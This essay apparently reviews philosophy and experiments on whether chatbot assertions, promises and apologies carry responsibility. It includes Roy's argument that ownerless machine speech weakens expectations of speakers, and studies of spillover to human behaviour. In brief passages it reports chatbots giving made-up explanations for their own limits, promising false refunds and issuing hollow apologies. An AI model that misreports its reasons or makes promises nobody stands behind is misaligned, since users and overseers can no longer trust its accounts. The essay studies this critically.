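In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not on his good will towards them. Trust, as Baier understood it, depends on the other person's good will, so that person can betray it.

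This is a stricter sense of trust than the one in most experiments on chatbots. Participants who rate their trust in an AI are probably reporting how likely they think it is to be right or helpful. Baier would call that reliance, unless they also think it means well. (She uses "reliance" for depending on something in general, and not only for the act of using an answer.)

If a chatbot has no good will, the patient who believed it about ginger has good reason to be disappointed, but it hasn't betrayed her. A hospital that gave her the chatbot without testing it might have betrayed her. The ferry company can also betray a customer, for example if it learns that the chatbot's promises of refunds are false and lets it keep making them.

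Some users' attitudes may fall between the two. Williams and Bayne mention "quasi-trust", in which people think a machine *ought* to be right, not just that it usually is. Someone with this attitude could understandably feel let down by a chatbot, but the feeling wouldn't show that the chatbot was capable of betraying anyone.

### Giving one's word, or giving evidence

The philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman hold that telling someone something offers more than evidence. Suppose a man sees his wife's wet umbrella in the hall and concludes that it is raining. The umbrella is evidence, but it would become worthless as evidence if he learned that she had held it under the tap to make him think it was raining. When she tells him it is raining, she also intends to make him think so, but knowing this doesn't normally make him believe her any less.

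Moran's explanation is that she has taken responsibility for the truth of what she says. The husband has her assurance, and if she is wrong he can complain to her. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If the husband goes to the window to check, she may reasonably be a little offended.

If Moran and Hinchman are right, and a chatbot can't take responsibility for its words, its answer is at most evidence. That needn't make it less reliable than a person's word, since a good thermometer is better evidence of the temperature than most people's opinions. But users have to judge for themselves how good the evidence is, and they mostly do this badly. A patient who believed her doctor's claim that ginger works better than chemotherapy could say that she had the doctor's word for it, but if she believed the same claim from a chatbot, she would have misjudged a piece of evidence.

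The usual objection to this view is that eavesdroppers can learn from a speaker who has given them no assurance. Somebody who overhears the wife through a wall has no right to complain if she is wrong, yet he seems to learn that it is raining just as well as her husband does. The speaker's assurance may therefore matter more for who can complain than for who can learn. This would explain why people learn so much from chatbots even though nobody has given them an assurance.

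In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) describes and then rejects another argument, from the philosophers Freiman and Miller, for treating human and computer speech alike. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since travellers learn the same thing from both. A defender of chatbots can call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and concede that it involves no beliefs or intentions. People may still gain knowledge from it in the same way as they do from the employee's, if what matters is that the right information reliably causes the right sentence.

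Almotahari argues that people don't gain knowledge from a chatbot in the same way as from a human speaker. In an ideal conversation, each speaker takes account of what the other wants to find out. He calls this "discursive respect", and says that anyone who receives it owes it in return. Walking off while a person is answering a question is rude, but closing the browser while a chatbot is answering wrongs nobody. If the chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. Since they don't, he concludes that it has none. It may still pass on knowledge as a clock does, or as some animals do with reliable signals.

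What users owe a chatbot may not show what the chatbot lacks. Almotahari allows that an adult can show discursive respect for a very young child without the child owing it in return. A defender of chatbots might say that users are excused in a similar way, because a chatbot loses nothing if they leave. Almotahari would answer that such exchanges aren't ideal conversations. But many human exchanges aren't either, and he accepts that people may often learn from uncooperative speakers whom they have other reasons to think reliable.

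The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because both sides can agree that a traveller learns the gate number from a computer, and that an employee who reads out announcements all day without thinking may be no different from the computer. The argument for quasi-assertion is quite convincing for plain facts, but it doesn't cover the refund. The woman wanted the company to owe her the money, and accurate information about its policy wouldn't have given her that.

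### What a chatbot's "I'm sorry" lacks

Magnus and colleagues think that apologies are harder for a chatbot than assertions. Apologising is a clear example of an act performed by speaking, and it matters who performs it. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of an ideal apology, including accepting blame, feeling regret and committing not to do the same thing again. A recorded apology for the delay on a bank's telephone line clearly has two of them, and perhaps one or two more. Magnus and colleagues call this kind "rote".

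Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one. In one example, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be, before asking what the question had been about. People would soon ignore anyone who apologised that readily to every complaint. They add that even if a chatbot does better afterwards, the improvement doesn't come from a decision that its apology expressed.

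A user who pretends that a chatbot has asserted something can learn about the world that way, but pretending that it has apologised teaches the user nothing beyond the pretence. According to Magnus and colleagues, the one exception would be a chatbot that apologised more for serious mistakes than for trivial ones and refused to apologise when it had been right, because its apologies would carry information.

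Their argument suggests that a chatbot's apology is what Austin calls a misfire. A hollow apology comes from someone who could have meant it, and on their account a chatbot couldn't. Someone who thinks chatbots have beliefs and intentions might instead call the apology hollow, since a chatbot could have both and still feel no regret. Misfire seems the better description for the man with the coffee machine, but not necessarily for the woman with the dog. If the ferry company has decided to apologise to stranded customers, it can do so through a chatbot as well as by letter. The apology then takes place, and it is hollow if the company doesn't intend to put anything right.

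### Which apologies people prefer

Whatever these apologies are, users prefer some to others. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the same three philosophers worked on with IBM researchers and others. The 162 participants read about a woman named Alice, who pointed out a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had either given the wrong time for a booking, suggested nursing or teaching when she had asked for something involving problem-solving, or cited an article that didn't exist.

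Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies, drawn from three types. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one gave a cause for the mistake, such as a mix-up over time zones. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and mentioned how the mistake might have affected Alice. The same successful correction followed every apology.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
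| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Across all the mistakes, people most often preferred explanatory apologies, followed by empathic and then rote ones. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, while only 8% mentioned accountability. Some people who rejected the explanatory apology thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. That may be why it did worse after the stereotyped advice, where the chatbot blamed its training data. Of those who chose the rote apology, 61% liked that it was short.

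An explanation is useful only if it is true, and participants couldn't check whether it was. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot why it couldn't provide links. It first cited copyright and neutrality. When pressed, it said that it had no insight into the policy and shouldn't have made those claims. It apologised each time. People who prefer apologies with explanations may therefore be rewarding made-up explanations.

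Participants also rated how much chatbots in general control their actions and are responsible for them and their consequences. The average rating was 2.5 out of 7. In their comments, 39% said a chatbot is only code, 31% pointed to the people who make or use it, and 30% said a machine without consciousness can't be responsible. One wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." These answers were about chatbots in general, so they don't show whom people blamed for any of Alice's three problems.

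Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that views about responsibility shaped which apologies people preferred, but their evidence is weak. Their analysis of individual differences included responsibility ratings, but these aren't among the significant results they report. People who saw chatbots as less capable of thinking, feeling and telling right from wrong were more likely to choose the empathic apology. They may have found it more considerate without believing that the chatbot was sorry.

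The experiment can't show whether an apology was needed, because every version included one and Alice always got a correct answer afterwards. The man with the coffee machine got an apology and another wrong instruction, and he might well have preferred the right instruction with no apology.

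## The argument that machine speech weakens expectations of speakers

Deb Roy, who directs the Center for Constructive Communication at MIT, argues in *Words Without Consequence* (Roy, 2026) that living with speech that has no speaker behind it changes what people expect when somebody promises, apologises or gives advice. The essay appeared in *The Atlantic* in February 2026. The man with the coffee machine lost very little when a chatbot apologised to him and then gave him another wrong instruction, but he may get hundreds of such apologies over the next few years, at work, on his phone and on his bank's website.

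The argument has five premises:

1. Words bind because a speaker can lose something by them.
2. Chatbots produce binding forms of words, such as "I promise" and "I'm sorry", without a speaker who can lose anything.
3. Fluent speech makes listeners expect someone to be responsible for it, even when they know it comes from a machine.
4. Repeated exposure teaches listeners to accept words that nobody owns.
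5. Listeners carry this lesson over to what people say.

If all five are true, promises, apologies and advice lose some of their force, even when they come from people.

Roy leaves premise 5 largely implicit, though the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the man might learn to ignore a chatbot's apologies but still expect as much as ever from a repairman's. The first two premises are mostly philosophical, while the other three are psychological claims that researchers could test. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Roy yet, but several writers have defended or attacked parts of the same argument.

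### What a speaker can lose

Suppose a neighbour promises to water a woman's tomatoes while she is away. If he forgets, she will be annoyed, she may tell the other neighbours, and next summer she will ask someone else. In a passage that MIT News reproduces, Roy lists social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation as the forces that tie speech to consequences. All of them require a lasting agent "whose future can be made worse by what they say", which here means that the neighbour who made the promise must be the same person who is later blamed for breaking it.

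This explanation accounts better for why people keep promises than for why they ought to. Suppose a man promises a dying friend, with nobody else in the room, to look after the friend's dog. The friend will never find out whether he did, and nobody else can complain, but most people would say the man is still bound. Roy could answer that such promises bind people because ordinary promises do, and that breaking ordinary promises does have consequences. That is plausible, but it means that the practice of promising can survive many promises that people can break without consequences.

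A lot of ordinary speech also creates commitments without depending on a single vulnerable speaker. When a railway announces that the 8:15 will run on Boxing Day, the announcement commits the railway, even if the employee who typed it has since left. Bogumil Jarmulak, in an essay for the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, gives the older example of a bishop whose secretary drafts his letters. Each letter binds the bishop, even though signing it takes him almost no effort.

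The bishop fits Roy's premise because he can lose something by what he signs. The railway fits only if an organisation can count as a speaker, which seems reasonable, since a railway can lose passengers and a court can make it pay. But companies also run most chatbots, so accepting organisations as speakers makes it harder to say that chatbots have no speaker who can lose anything.

Anonymous speech is another possible exception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* points out that anonymity is relative, because one person may be able to identify a speaker whom another can't. A reporter usually knows who her unnamed source is, and she risks her own reputation by printing what he told her.

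Jarmulak's claim that readers have always disregarded anonymous pamphlets, however brilliant, is clearly too strong. Thomas Paine published *Common Sense* anonymously in 1776, and it persuaded many American colonists to support independence. They could judge his arguments without knowing who he was. But an anonymous promise to repay a loan would have been worthless. Roy's first premise is therefore much more convincing for promises than for claims that listeners can assess for themselves.

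Some speakers have little to lose even though everybody knows who they are. *Responsible AI and Learning to Language* (Wagner, 2026) mentions children, whom adults don't always hold fully accountable, and wealthy people who use lawyers and bureaucracy to shield themselves from the consequences of their actions. These examples show that people can live with some unreliable speakers and still expect others to be reliable. Parents who hear "I'll tidy my room tomorrow" for years still expect their friends to turn up when they said they would.

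### Whether anyone stands behind a chatbot

Roy writes that with language models "there is no such locus", meaning no lasting agent who could bear the consequences of speech. One objection is that a company can bear them, as Air Canada did when it had to honour its chatbot's promise of a discount. Roy replies that responsibility for a chatbot's words is spread across the developer, the deploying company and the user.

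Sharing responsibility doesn't have to weaken it. If three people push a car into a river, its owner can hold each of them responsible. But those three knew what they were doing, whereas nobody at the developer or the ferry company chose the false sentence about dogs. In practice, each party can also blame the others. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed a user less when the story included a careless developer, which gives some support to Roy's reply.

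chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, starts from the same view of chatbots and reaches the opposite conclusion. Because the machine contains no agent, every consequence must trace back to a human decision, so human responsibility becomes more concentrated. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) objects that no single person fully controls what a model produces in a particular conversation.

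But people are often responsible for words they didn't control. A newspaper editor may have to answer for an article she never read, because she chose the reporters and decided how carefully to check their work. A company that deploys a chatbot makes similar decisions. So a lack of control over each sentence isn't enough to establish Roy's second premise.

The way companies defend themselves makes the premise more plausible. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes firms that advertise wellness apps with words such as "clinical-grade" and then rely on disclaimers when someone is harmed. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe OpenAI's response to the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself. The company argued in a single document that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech and that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy.

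This example shows the inconsistency Boyd complains about better than Boyd's own, which combined arguments from two different companies. The two arguments are still compatible, because inaccurate speech, such as a newspaper horoscope, can be legally protected. But a company that makes both arguments is claiming a speaker's freedom without offering to vouch for what was said.

Another example in Stanger and Schneier's article is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, xAI blamed a code update that it described as independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name. If an employee wrote the apology, it came from someone who could lose something by making it, but readers saw the name of a program.

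The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant give Roy some independent support in *Find the Gap* (2024). They are concerned about a vulnerability gap, in which people are vulnerable to AI systems in ways that the systems are not vulnerable to people. Many writers think AI creates gaps in responsibility because nobody fully understands or controls it. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people also have limited understanding and control of their own actions, and still hold one another responsible.

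A company that deploys a chatbot is vulnerable to losing money, so the chatbot's promise of a £200 refund can have real force. The company's employees can feel ashamed in front of a customer, but the company itself can't. Roy's second premise therefore seems stronger for apologies than for promises of money.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that better models won't change this. On Fenoglio's view, the structure of a conversation with a chatbot means that only the human participants can be accountable, and that what a reply amounts to in practice depends entirely on what people do with it. If Fenoglio is right, greater accuracy alone will not make the second premise false. But more accurate chatbots would have fewer mistakes to apologise for, so users would see fewer empty apologies.

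### Expecting responsibility from a machine

Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, describes an ethical "default setting" in conversation, in which each person has to assume that the other owns their words, just as they own theirs. Michael quotes this passage in the newsletter essay *Owning Our Words* and suggests that text from a language model can feel uncanny because nobody owns it. Roy's third premise implies almost the reverse, that fluent text makes people assume a machine owns its words.

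Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, also argue that a chatbot's replies invoke the norms of conversation, including cooperation and trust. Users therefore treat the replies as if a competent person had meant them, even though they know the system is automated. Magnus and colleagues add that most users have probably never thought much about what a chatbot's apology is. Someone who decides on reflection that the apology is empty may still respond to it during a conversation.

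These arguments don't distinguish the expectation that an answer will be right from the expectation that someone will be responsible if it is wrong. A person who follows a sat nav into a field expected the directions to be right, but he needn't have thought that the sat nav would be responsible if they were wrong. Most experiments on chatbots measure the first expectation.

The evidence on whether people hold machines responsible is mixed. Ashktorab and colleagues' participants rated chatbots an average of 2.5 out of 7 for control and responsibility, but Carro and Lagnado's participants assigned a lot of blame to an AI that hacked bank accounts. People may deny that machines are responsible in general and still blame one that has done something terrible. Roy's argument requires people to expect responsibility in everyday exchanges too, such as when a chatbot promises to remember something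 and doesn't.

An argument from Löhr could help. People have no vocabulary for talking with chatbots except the one they use with each other, and words such as "promise" and "request" imply duties. In ordinary conversation, both sides may also treat a statement as agreed if nobody challenges it, and either can say later, "But you told me the museum was open." Users talk to chatbots in this way too.

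The words people use are weak evidence of what they expect, though. People say that a clock tells the time, but they don't feel betrayed when it stops. Roy would have better evidence if users were more likely to feel wronged or demand an explanation after a chatbot broke a promise than after a fault in a program that doesn't talk.

### Learning to accept words that nobody owns

According to the fourth premise, people learn from many small disappointments. The chatbot apologizes to the man, but its next answer is no better and no one faces any consequences. After enough of this, he stops looking for a speaker behind the words. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar process in which people gradually lose the skill and motivation to weigh evidence because they come to see getting a finished answer as normal. Their argument is about thinking, so it doesn't show that people's expectations of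 speakers change in the same way.

Theatre is a counterexample to this argument. Audiences have watched actors swear oaths and marry each other for well over two thousand years, and people still distinguish these performances from real promises and take their own weddings seriously.

A defender of Roy can reply that a chatbot apologises to a real person for a real mistake, while an actor in a play makes a promise to another character, and the stage and curtain show the audience that it is fiction.

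Magnus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a character in a computer game. If the character apologises for stealing the player's gold, both the theft and the apology are part of the game. If it apologises for forgetting the player's real birthday, the player has to pretend that it has feelings about him. Companies can encourage people to confuse the two. The maker of the companion chatbot Replika, for instance, advertises it as "the AI companion who cares".

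Recorded announcements are a closer comparison than the theatre. For decades, people on hold have heard that their call is important and that the bank apologises for the delay. These words are addressed to them, concern a real problem and aren't marked as fiction. Most callers seem to have learned to ignore them, which supports the claim that exposure changes how people hear such words. But callers still seem to expect an apology from a friend who turns up an hour late, which counts against the claim that the change carries over to human speakers. Unlike a recorded apology, a chatbot's fits the particular complaint, so it may be harder to ignore, or to keep separate from what a friend says.

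"Accept" is also ambiguous in this premise. People might accept ownerless words by becoming content with them, so that a well-worded apology is enough and nothing needs to follow. That would make apologising easier for everyone, including those who don't mean it. Or people might accept that such words are worthless and stop listening, which would make it harder to apologise sincerely. Either change could weaken apologies, but researchers who looked for only one could miss the other.

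### If the expectation never goes away

The third and fourth premises are in tension. If exposure removes the expectation of responsibility in experienced users, then fluent speech doesn't reliably make people expect responsibility when they know they are dealing with a machine.

Both premises could still be true in some form, and each way of reconciling them leads to different predictions. The last row below gives a rival explanation, on which the first four premises may be roughly right but the fifth is false:

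| What happens with repeated use | How heavy users react to a chatbot's empty apology | How they react to a person's empty apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expectation fades | They expect nothing to follow and aren't let down | They expect less than light users do |
| The expectation stays, but people stop acting on it | They feel let down but no longer complain | They feel let down but complain less than light users do |
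| The first reaction stays, but the considered judgement changes | It soothes them at first, then they dismiss it | It soothes them at first, then they doubt it more than light users do |
| People learn a separate rule for chatbots | They expect nothing to follow | They react as light users do |

If the expectation fades, the third premise is true mainly of beginners. Weizenbaum's secretary would fit, because she had only just started using ELIZA when she asked him to leave the room. Her story doesn't show how years of conversations would have affected her. One of Pyae's frequent chatbot users had come to find apologies suspicious, which also fits, though that is only one person.

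Roy's argument is strongest if people keep the expectation but stop acting on it. Both premises then remain true of the same person at once. A person who hears "I'm sorry" still expects something to follow, but has learned from experience that objecting is pointless. This would also help explain the step from chatbots to people, because the same expectation applies to both and the habit of letting things go could carry over with it.

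But the cause of that habit may be missing when people deal with each other. Complaining to a chatbot rarely achieves much, whereas someone who complains to a neighbour about dead tomatoes may well get an apology and a new plant. If people learn from what happens after they complain, they will learn something different from the neighbour than from the chatbot. To predict a change in how people treat each other, Roy needs a reason why what they learn from chatbots would override what they learn from people.

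### From chatbots to people

Philosophers who agree with Roy that chatbots can't give their word differ about how much harm will follow. The Blog of the APA's *Punk's Original Values in the Age of Idiocy ("AI")* (2025) argues that writing is always to some degree an act of conscience and that "when we write, we give our word," but reports no great alarm about chatbots in the teaching of writing. Talbot Brewer is more worried. In an essay described in Mars Hill Audio's *We are not "stochastic parrots"*, he argues that chatbots have left our understanding of words "teetering".

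Machine speech might also make people's words more valuable. If most apologies come from machines, an apology delivered in person could mean more than it used to. Jarmulak compares words with coins to explain how either outcome could happen. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good when everybody has to accept both at the same face value, because people spend the coins with little silver and keep the better ones. Thiers's law says that good money drives out bad once people may refuse the bad coins. With words, the outcome depends on whether listeners can tell which ones somebody stands behind.

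In an invented example, a manager receives 100 pieces of work late. At first, 50 of the people responsible take the trouble to apologise, and 40 of them deliver their next piece on time. Of the 50 who don't apologise, 20 deliver their next piece on time. So 80% of those who apologise are punctual the next time, compared with 40% of those who don't.

Then everyone gets a chatbot that can write apologies. Now all 100 apologise, but only 25 people, mostly the keenest, still write their own, and 24 of those are on time with the next piece. The other 75 use the chatbot, and 36 of them are on time. Nobody has become more or less punctual, but the value of an apology has changed:

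| Apology | Followed by punctual work |
| --- | --- |
| Before chatbots | 80% |
| With chatbots, if the manager can't tell who wrote it | 60% |
| With chatbots, written by the employee | 96% |
| With chatbots, written by the chatbot | 48% |

If the manager can't tell the apologies apart, she should take all of them less seriously, including those from people who wrote their own. If she can, she learns more from an apology in the employee's own words than she did from any apology before. The objection that people's own words gain by contrast therefore holds only where others can see the contrast. Jarmulak expects speech that requires some sacrifice from the speaker to move to settings where listeners can still judge it. For example, promises made in person might keep their force while promises made by email lose theirs.

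The manager discounts an email because she has correctly estimated its worth, not out of habit, and she would trust it again if a reliable label told her who wrote it. In Roy's argument, by contrast, people habitually apply to each other a lesson that was true only of machines. Labels would help much less with that, because the habit would affect how people take an apology even when they know a person wrote it.

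An earlier warning relies partly on the same uncertainty. In *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024), Schneier and Albert Fox Cahn suggest that people may become isolated and suspicious because they are never sure whether they are talking to a machine, and may treat the other party as inhuman either way. They also allow that language models may turn out to be little more than the next word processor and leave most of life unchanged.

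### Plato, Wiener and Berry

People worried about words without a responsible speaker long before computers existed. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejected writing because it would weaken people's memories. Socrates then compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but, when questioned, say nothing or repeat the same thing for ever. He adds that a written text also reaches people who won't understand it, and that it needs its author, whom he calls its father, to defend it when someone attacks it.

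Most of this complaint doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can answer questions, rephrase what the reader didn't understand and defend what it wrote. But when a book couldn't answer, readers were reminded that it had an author elsewhere who in principle could, whereas a chatbot answers without an author. It can also apologise or make a promise to a particular reader about their own problem, which a book can't do. This is the main difference between Roy's worry and Plato's.

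The history of writing is mildly reassuring. People developed signatures, publishers and footnotes, which help readers find out who is responsible for a text, and Plato himself wrote a great deal. But these practices took centuries to develop, and they relied on there being an author to find. Church Life Journal's *A Group Chat about Chat GPT 4* instead suggests reviving the spoken conversation and disputation that philosophers practised before print, since machines can imitate essays.

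Some philosophers think the whole complaint rests on a prejudice. *Does Writing have a Future?* criticises the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. It calls this description an example of "logocentrism", a term the philosopher Jacques Derrida made well known. He used it for the tradition that regards living speech, with a speaker present to mean it, as the real thing and writing as a poor copy.

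This is a reasonable challenge to the view that words mean nothing without a mind behind them. anotherpanacea, who doesn't rely on Derrida, likewise argues that a model's sentence can refer to a real court case and be true or false, whatever the model understands. But Roy's argument mainly concerns who bears the consequences of speech, and a woman who accepted everything Derrida wrote about authors could still want her £200 back.

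The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more concerned with decisions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that people who hand their responsibility over to a machine don't get rid of it, and that it will come back to them with much worse consequences. He thought the same danger arose in armies, government offices and corporations that use people as parts of a machine, so in his account people can abdicate their judgement without a computer. Roy's worry has a different starting point, because the man with the coffee machine only wanted coffee and wasn't trying to give up any responsibility.

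In "Standing by Words", an essay from more than forty years ago, the writer Wendell Berry found ownerless language among officials. He examined the published proceedings of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where experts discussed how to tell the public about a possible meltdown. As Michael recounts, Berry thought the experts had trained themselves to leave human beings, including themselves, out of what they said, and so couldn't admit even to each other that many people were in danger. Berry wrote that his concern was for the accountability of language and "hence, for the accountability of the users of language".

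The commissioners had names and jobs to lose, so Berry's example shows that a vulnerable speaker isn't enough to make speech responsible. Berry also had the impression that language had been growing less reliable for about 150 years. If he was right, Roy's conclusion is harder to test, because researchers who found that promises carry less weight in 2030 than in 2020 couldn't simply attribute the change to chatbots. But Berry offered only an impression, and people have probably complained about the decline of language in every century.

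### Making someone answerable

Roy has since proposed a remedy. In an MIT News interview, *Building accountability behind our words — and AI's — in civic conversations* (Dizikes, 2026), he argues that someone should be "answerable" for every piece of text in public life, however it was produced. The interview followed a second essay by Roy, "Who stands behind the words?", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One problem it mentions is the public comments that governments invite on new policies. Officials had mostly learned to spot mass-produced fakes, but AI can write comments that look as if real people sent them.

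Roy's centre uses AI to find themes in group discussions about civic issues. Participants can check and override its output at each important step, and a person remains responsible for every public comment. If someone agrees to answer for machine-written text, it has a speaker with something to lose. This suggests that Roy's second premise describes how people currently use chatbots rather than an unavoidable feature of the text.

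Jarmulak argues that someone who signs a text also indicates that she has judged it. The bishop can sign what his secretary wrote because he can read it and knows whether it is true, but he couldn't properly sign a letter in a language he doesn't know. The same is true of someone who signs a chatbot's legal argument without being able to follow it. She meets Roy's first condition because she can still lose by signing, but her signature gives the reader little assurance that the argument is right.

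Professions deal with this by requiring competence as well as a name. anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer called Lee who cited a nonexistent case, *Matter of Bourguignon*. She was answerable because she had been admitted to the bar, which expects lawyers to find and read the cases they cite and could take away her right to practise. Most people who send a chatbot's advice to a friend have no licence that could be taken away. Wagner proposes a looser standard for everyone else, caring less about whether people's words are original and more about whether they will answer for them.

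Even if governments adopted Roy's proposal in full, people would still encounter most of the chatbot apologies and promises they do now, because the proposal covers public text and most of these occur in private conversations. The man would still read that the chatbot was sorry and find that nothing followed from the apology.

As a remedy for those conversations, Magnus and colleagues consider having chatbots avoid the word "I", so that they wouldn't produce anything that looked like an apology. The man would read "That instruction was wrong. Try the Maintenance menu." They don't insist on this, because first-person language may make chatbots easier to use. But leaving out the apology would be easy to try, and the man would still have found out that his machine has no menus.

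## Whether habits formed with chatbots carry over to people

After a year of chatbot apologies that led to no action, the man with the coffee machine may take less notice of them. He may also have stopped expecting the manufacturer to correct its chatbot's mistakes. He may even doubt a repairman who apologises. And he may have started apologising more carelessly, perhaps with messages that a chatbot wrote.

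These changes concern chatbots, companies, other people and himself, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. If he only ignores chatbots' apologies, he has learned something true about chatbots, and nothing has carried over. Roy's conclusion is about other people, so a change in the man's own apologies would matter to it indirectly. If he apologised carelessly for long enough, his friends would have good reason to expect less of him, even if they had never used a chatbot.

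### Chatbots and companies

One frequent chatbot user in Pyae's study had come to find chatbot apologies suspicious, but there is little systematic evidence of how such expectations develop. Ashktorab and colleagues asked people on a single occasion which apologies they preferred, so their experiment can't show how a year of apologies changes what people expect.

There is even less evidence about companies. Most of YouGov's respondents thought companies should be responsible for their chatbots' mistakes, but YouGov would have to repeat the survey to detect a change. Expectations could also rise, since someone who reads that Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's promise may expect more of other airlines.

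### Treating people differently after using a machine

Several experiments have tested whether a short exchange with a machine affects how people treat the next person they deal with. In the most recent, *How Human Is AI* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), American supervisors used ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. They then asked it to improve the statement, using a tone the researchers had assigned. Some blamed ChatGPT and told it to be ashamed, some praised it and told it to feel proud, and others were angry or neutral. Participants also asked it for advice on a dilemma about the same company.

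Afterwards, each participant wrote an email without AI to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting a critical test before a product release. The emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT were more negative:

| Measure | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Unfriendliness and hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

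The analysis covered only 151 emails, or about 38 per group. Bernays and colleagues report that neither the participants who praised ChatGPT nor those who blamed it differed significantly from the neutral group, so the gap between the two may exist because praise made people kinder, not because blame made them harsher. Participants also blamed ChatGPT because the researchers told them to. The experiment tests the effect of speaking harshly to a machine, whereas Roy is concerned with the effect of hearing empty words from one.

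Jamie's admission is close to the kind of speech Roy has in mind, but the researchers measured the emotion in the replies, not whether people expected Jamie to be more careful next time. A harsh reply could even mean the supervisor still holds Jamie fully responsible.

People can become more critical of others after talking to a chatbot, even without any instruction to be rude. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants believed they were working with an AI and others believed they were working with a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption ("Im bearly full!") that they believed another participant, Taylor, had written.

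In two studies with 1,261 participants in total, people who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. The difference in the first study was 0.24 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one from the AI group would give the lower rating about 57% of the time. The second study found similar differences, even when participants knew that Taylor wouldn't see the rating.

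Participants had also been more demanding with the supposed AI than with Alex, and Tey and colleagues think this attitude carried over to Taylor. They don't know how long it lasts, and suggest testing a "cool down" period before people evaluate each other's work. The effect didn't detectably vary with participants' experience with chatbots. That doesn't rule out a long-term change, because heavy users might judge people more harshly whichever partner they have just worked with.

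### Cooperation and punishment

Accepting a promise usually means relying on another person who could let you down. Experimenters can study this kind of reliance with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by letting the other down. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play ten rounds against a supposed bot or a supposed human. In both cases, the opponent was a simple program that followed one of four fixed strategies. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

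People who thought they had played a bot then cooperated less with a real person than people who thought they had played a human did. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first study and 0.74 times as high in the second. If 60% of people cooperated after playing a supposed human, these ratios would mean that about 42% and 53% cooperated after playing a supposed bot.

The second study gives the better estimate. In the first, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner wasn't real either, which could explain some of the drop. The researchers paired people differently in the second study, and this difference in suspicion disappeared. Participants had felt less empathy for the supposed bot, which seemed to account for part of the remaining effect.

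In the first study, people were more patient with a bot that never cooperated than with a supposed human who behaved the same way, and by the seventh round they were cooperating more with the bot. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may accept behaviour from bots that they wouldn't accept from humans, or may have been trying to get the bot to cooperate. The first explanation resembles Roy's claim that people learn to put up with machines that let them down. But these participants didn't become more patient with the next person, and their cooperation fell over the later rounds.

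People whose first partner had cooperated, or had copied their own moves, also cooperated more with the next person. This effect was about as strong after a bot as after a supposed human, but in the second study it disappeared within about five rounds. The bots played the game without talking, but the result suggests that a machine that keeps its promises could affect how people treat others differently from one that doesn't.

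*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to the question of holding people responsible. In the first game, either an AI or a human treated participants unfairly when dividing money or tasks. In the second, participants could punish a different person who had been unfair, but only by giving up some of their own reward.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished the unfair person, after unfair AI | Punished the unfair person, after unfair human |
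| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with real consequences | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

(Punishment was much rarer in the first experiment, probably because the later ones added a fair player whom participants could reward at the same time.)

After an AI treated them unfairly, people punished an unfair person less often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people blaming an AI less for unfairness, which weakens their desire to see anyone punished for it. Roy similarly argues that dealing with something that can't be blamed makes people slower to blame each other.

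But every participant had been treated unfairly. Without a group that was treated fairly, the experiments can't show whether the unfair AI made people indifferent or the unfair human made them angry. If anger explains the gap between the groups, people in the AI group may have behaved as they normally would. The AI also made no promises and gave no apologies. The gap was about 10 percentage points both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the effect doesn't depend on experience with chatbots.

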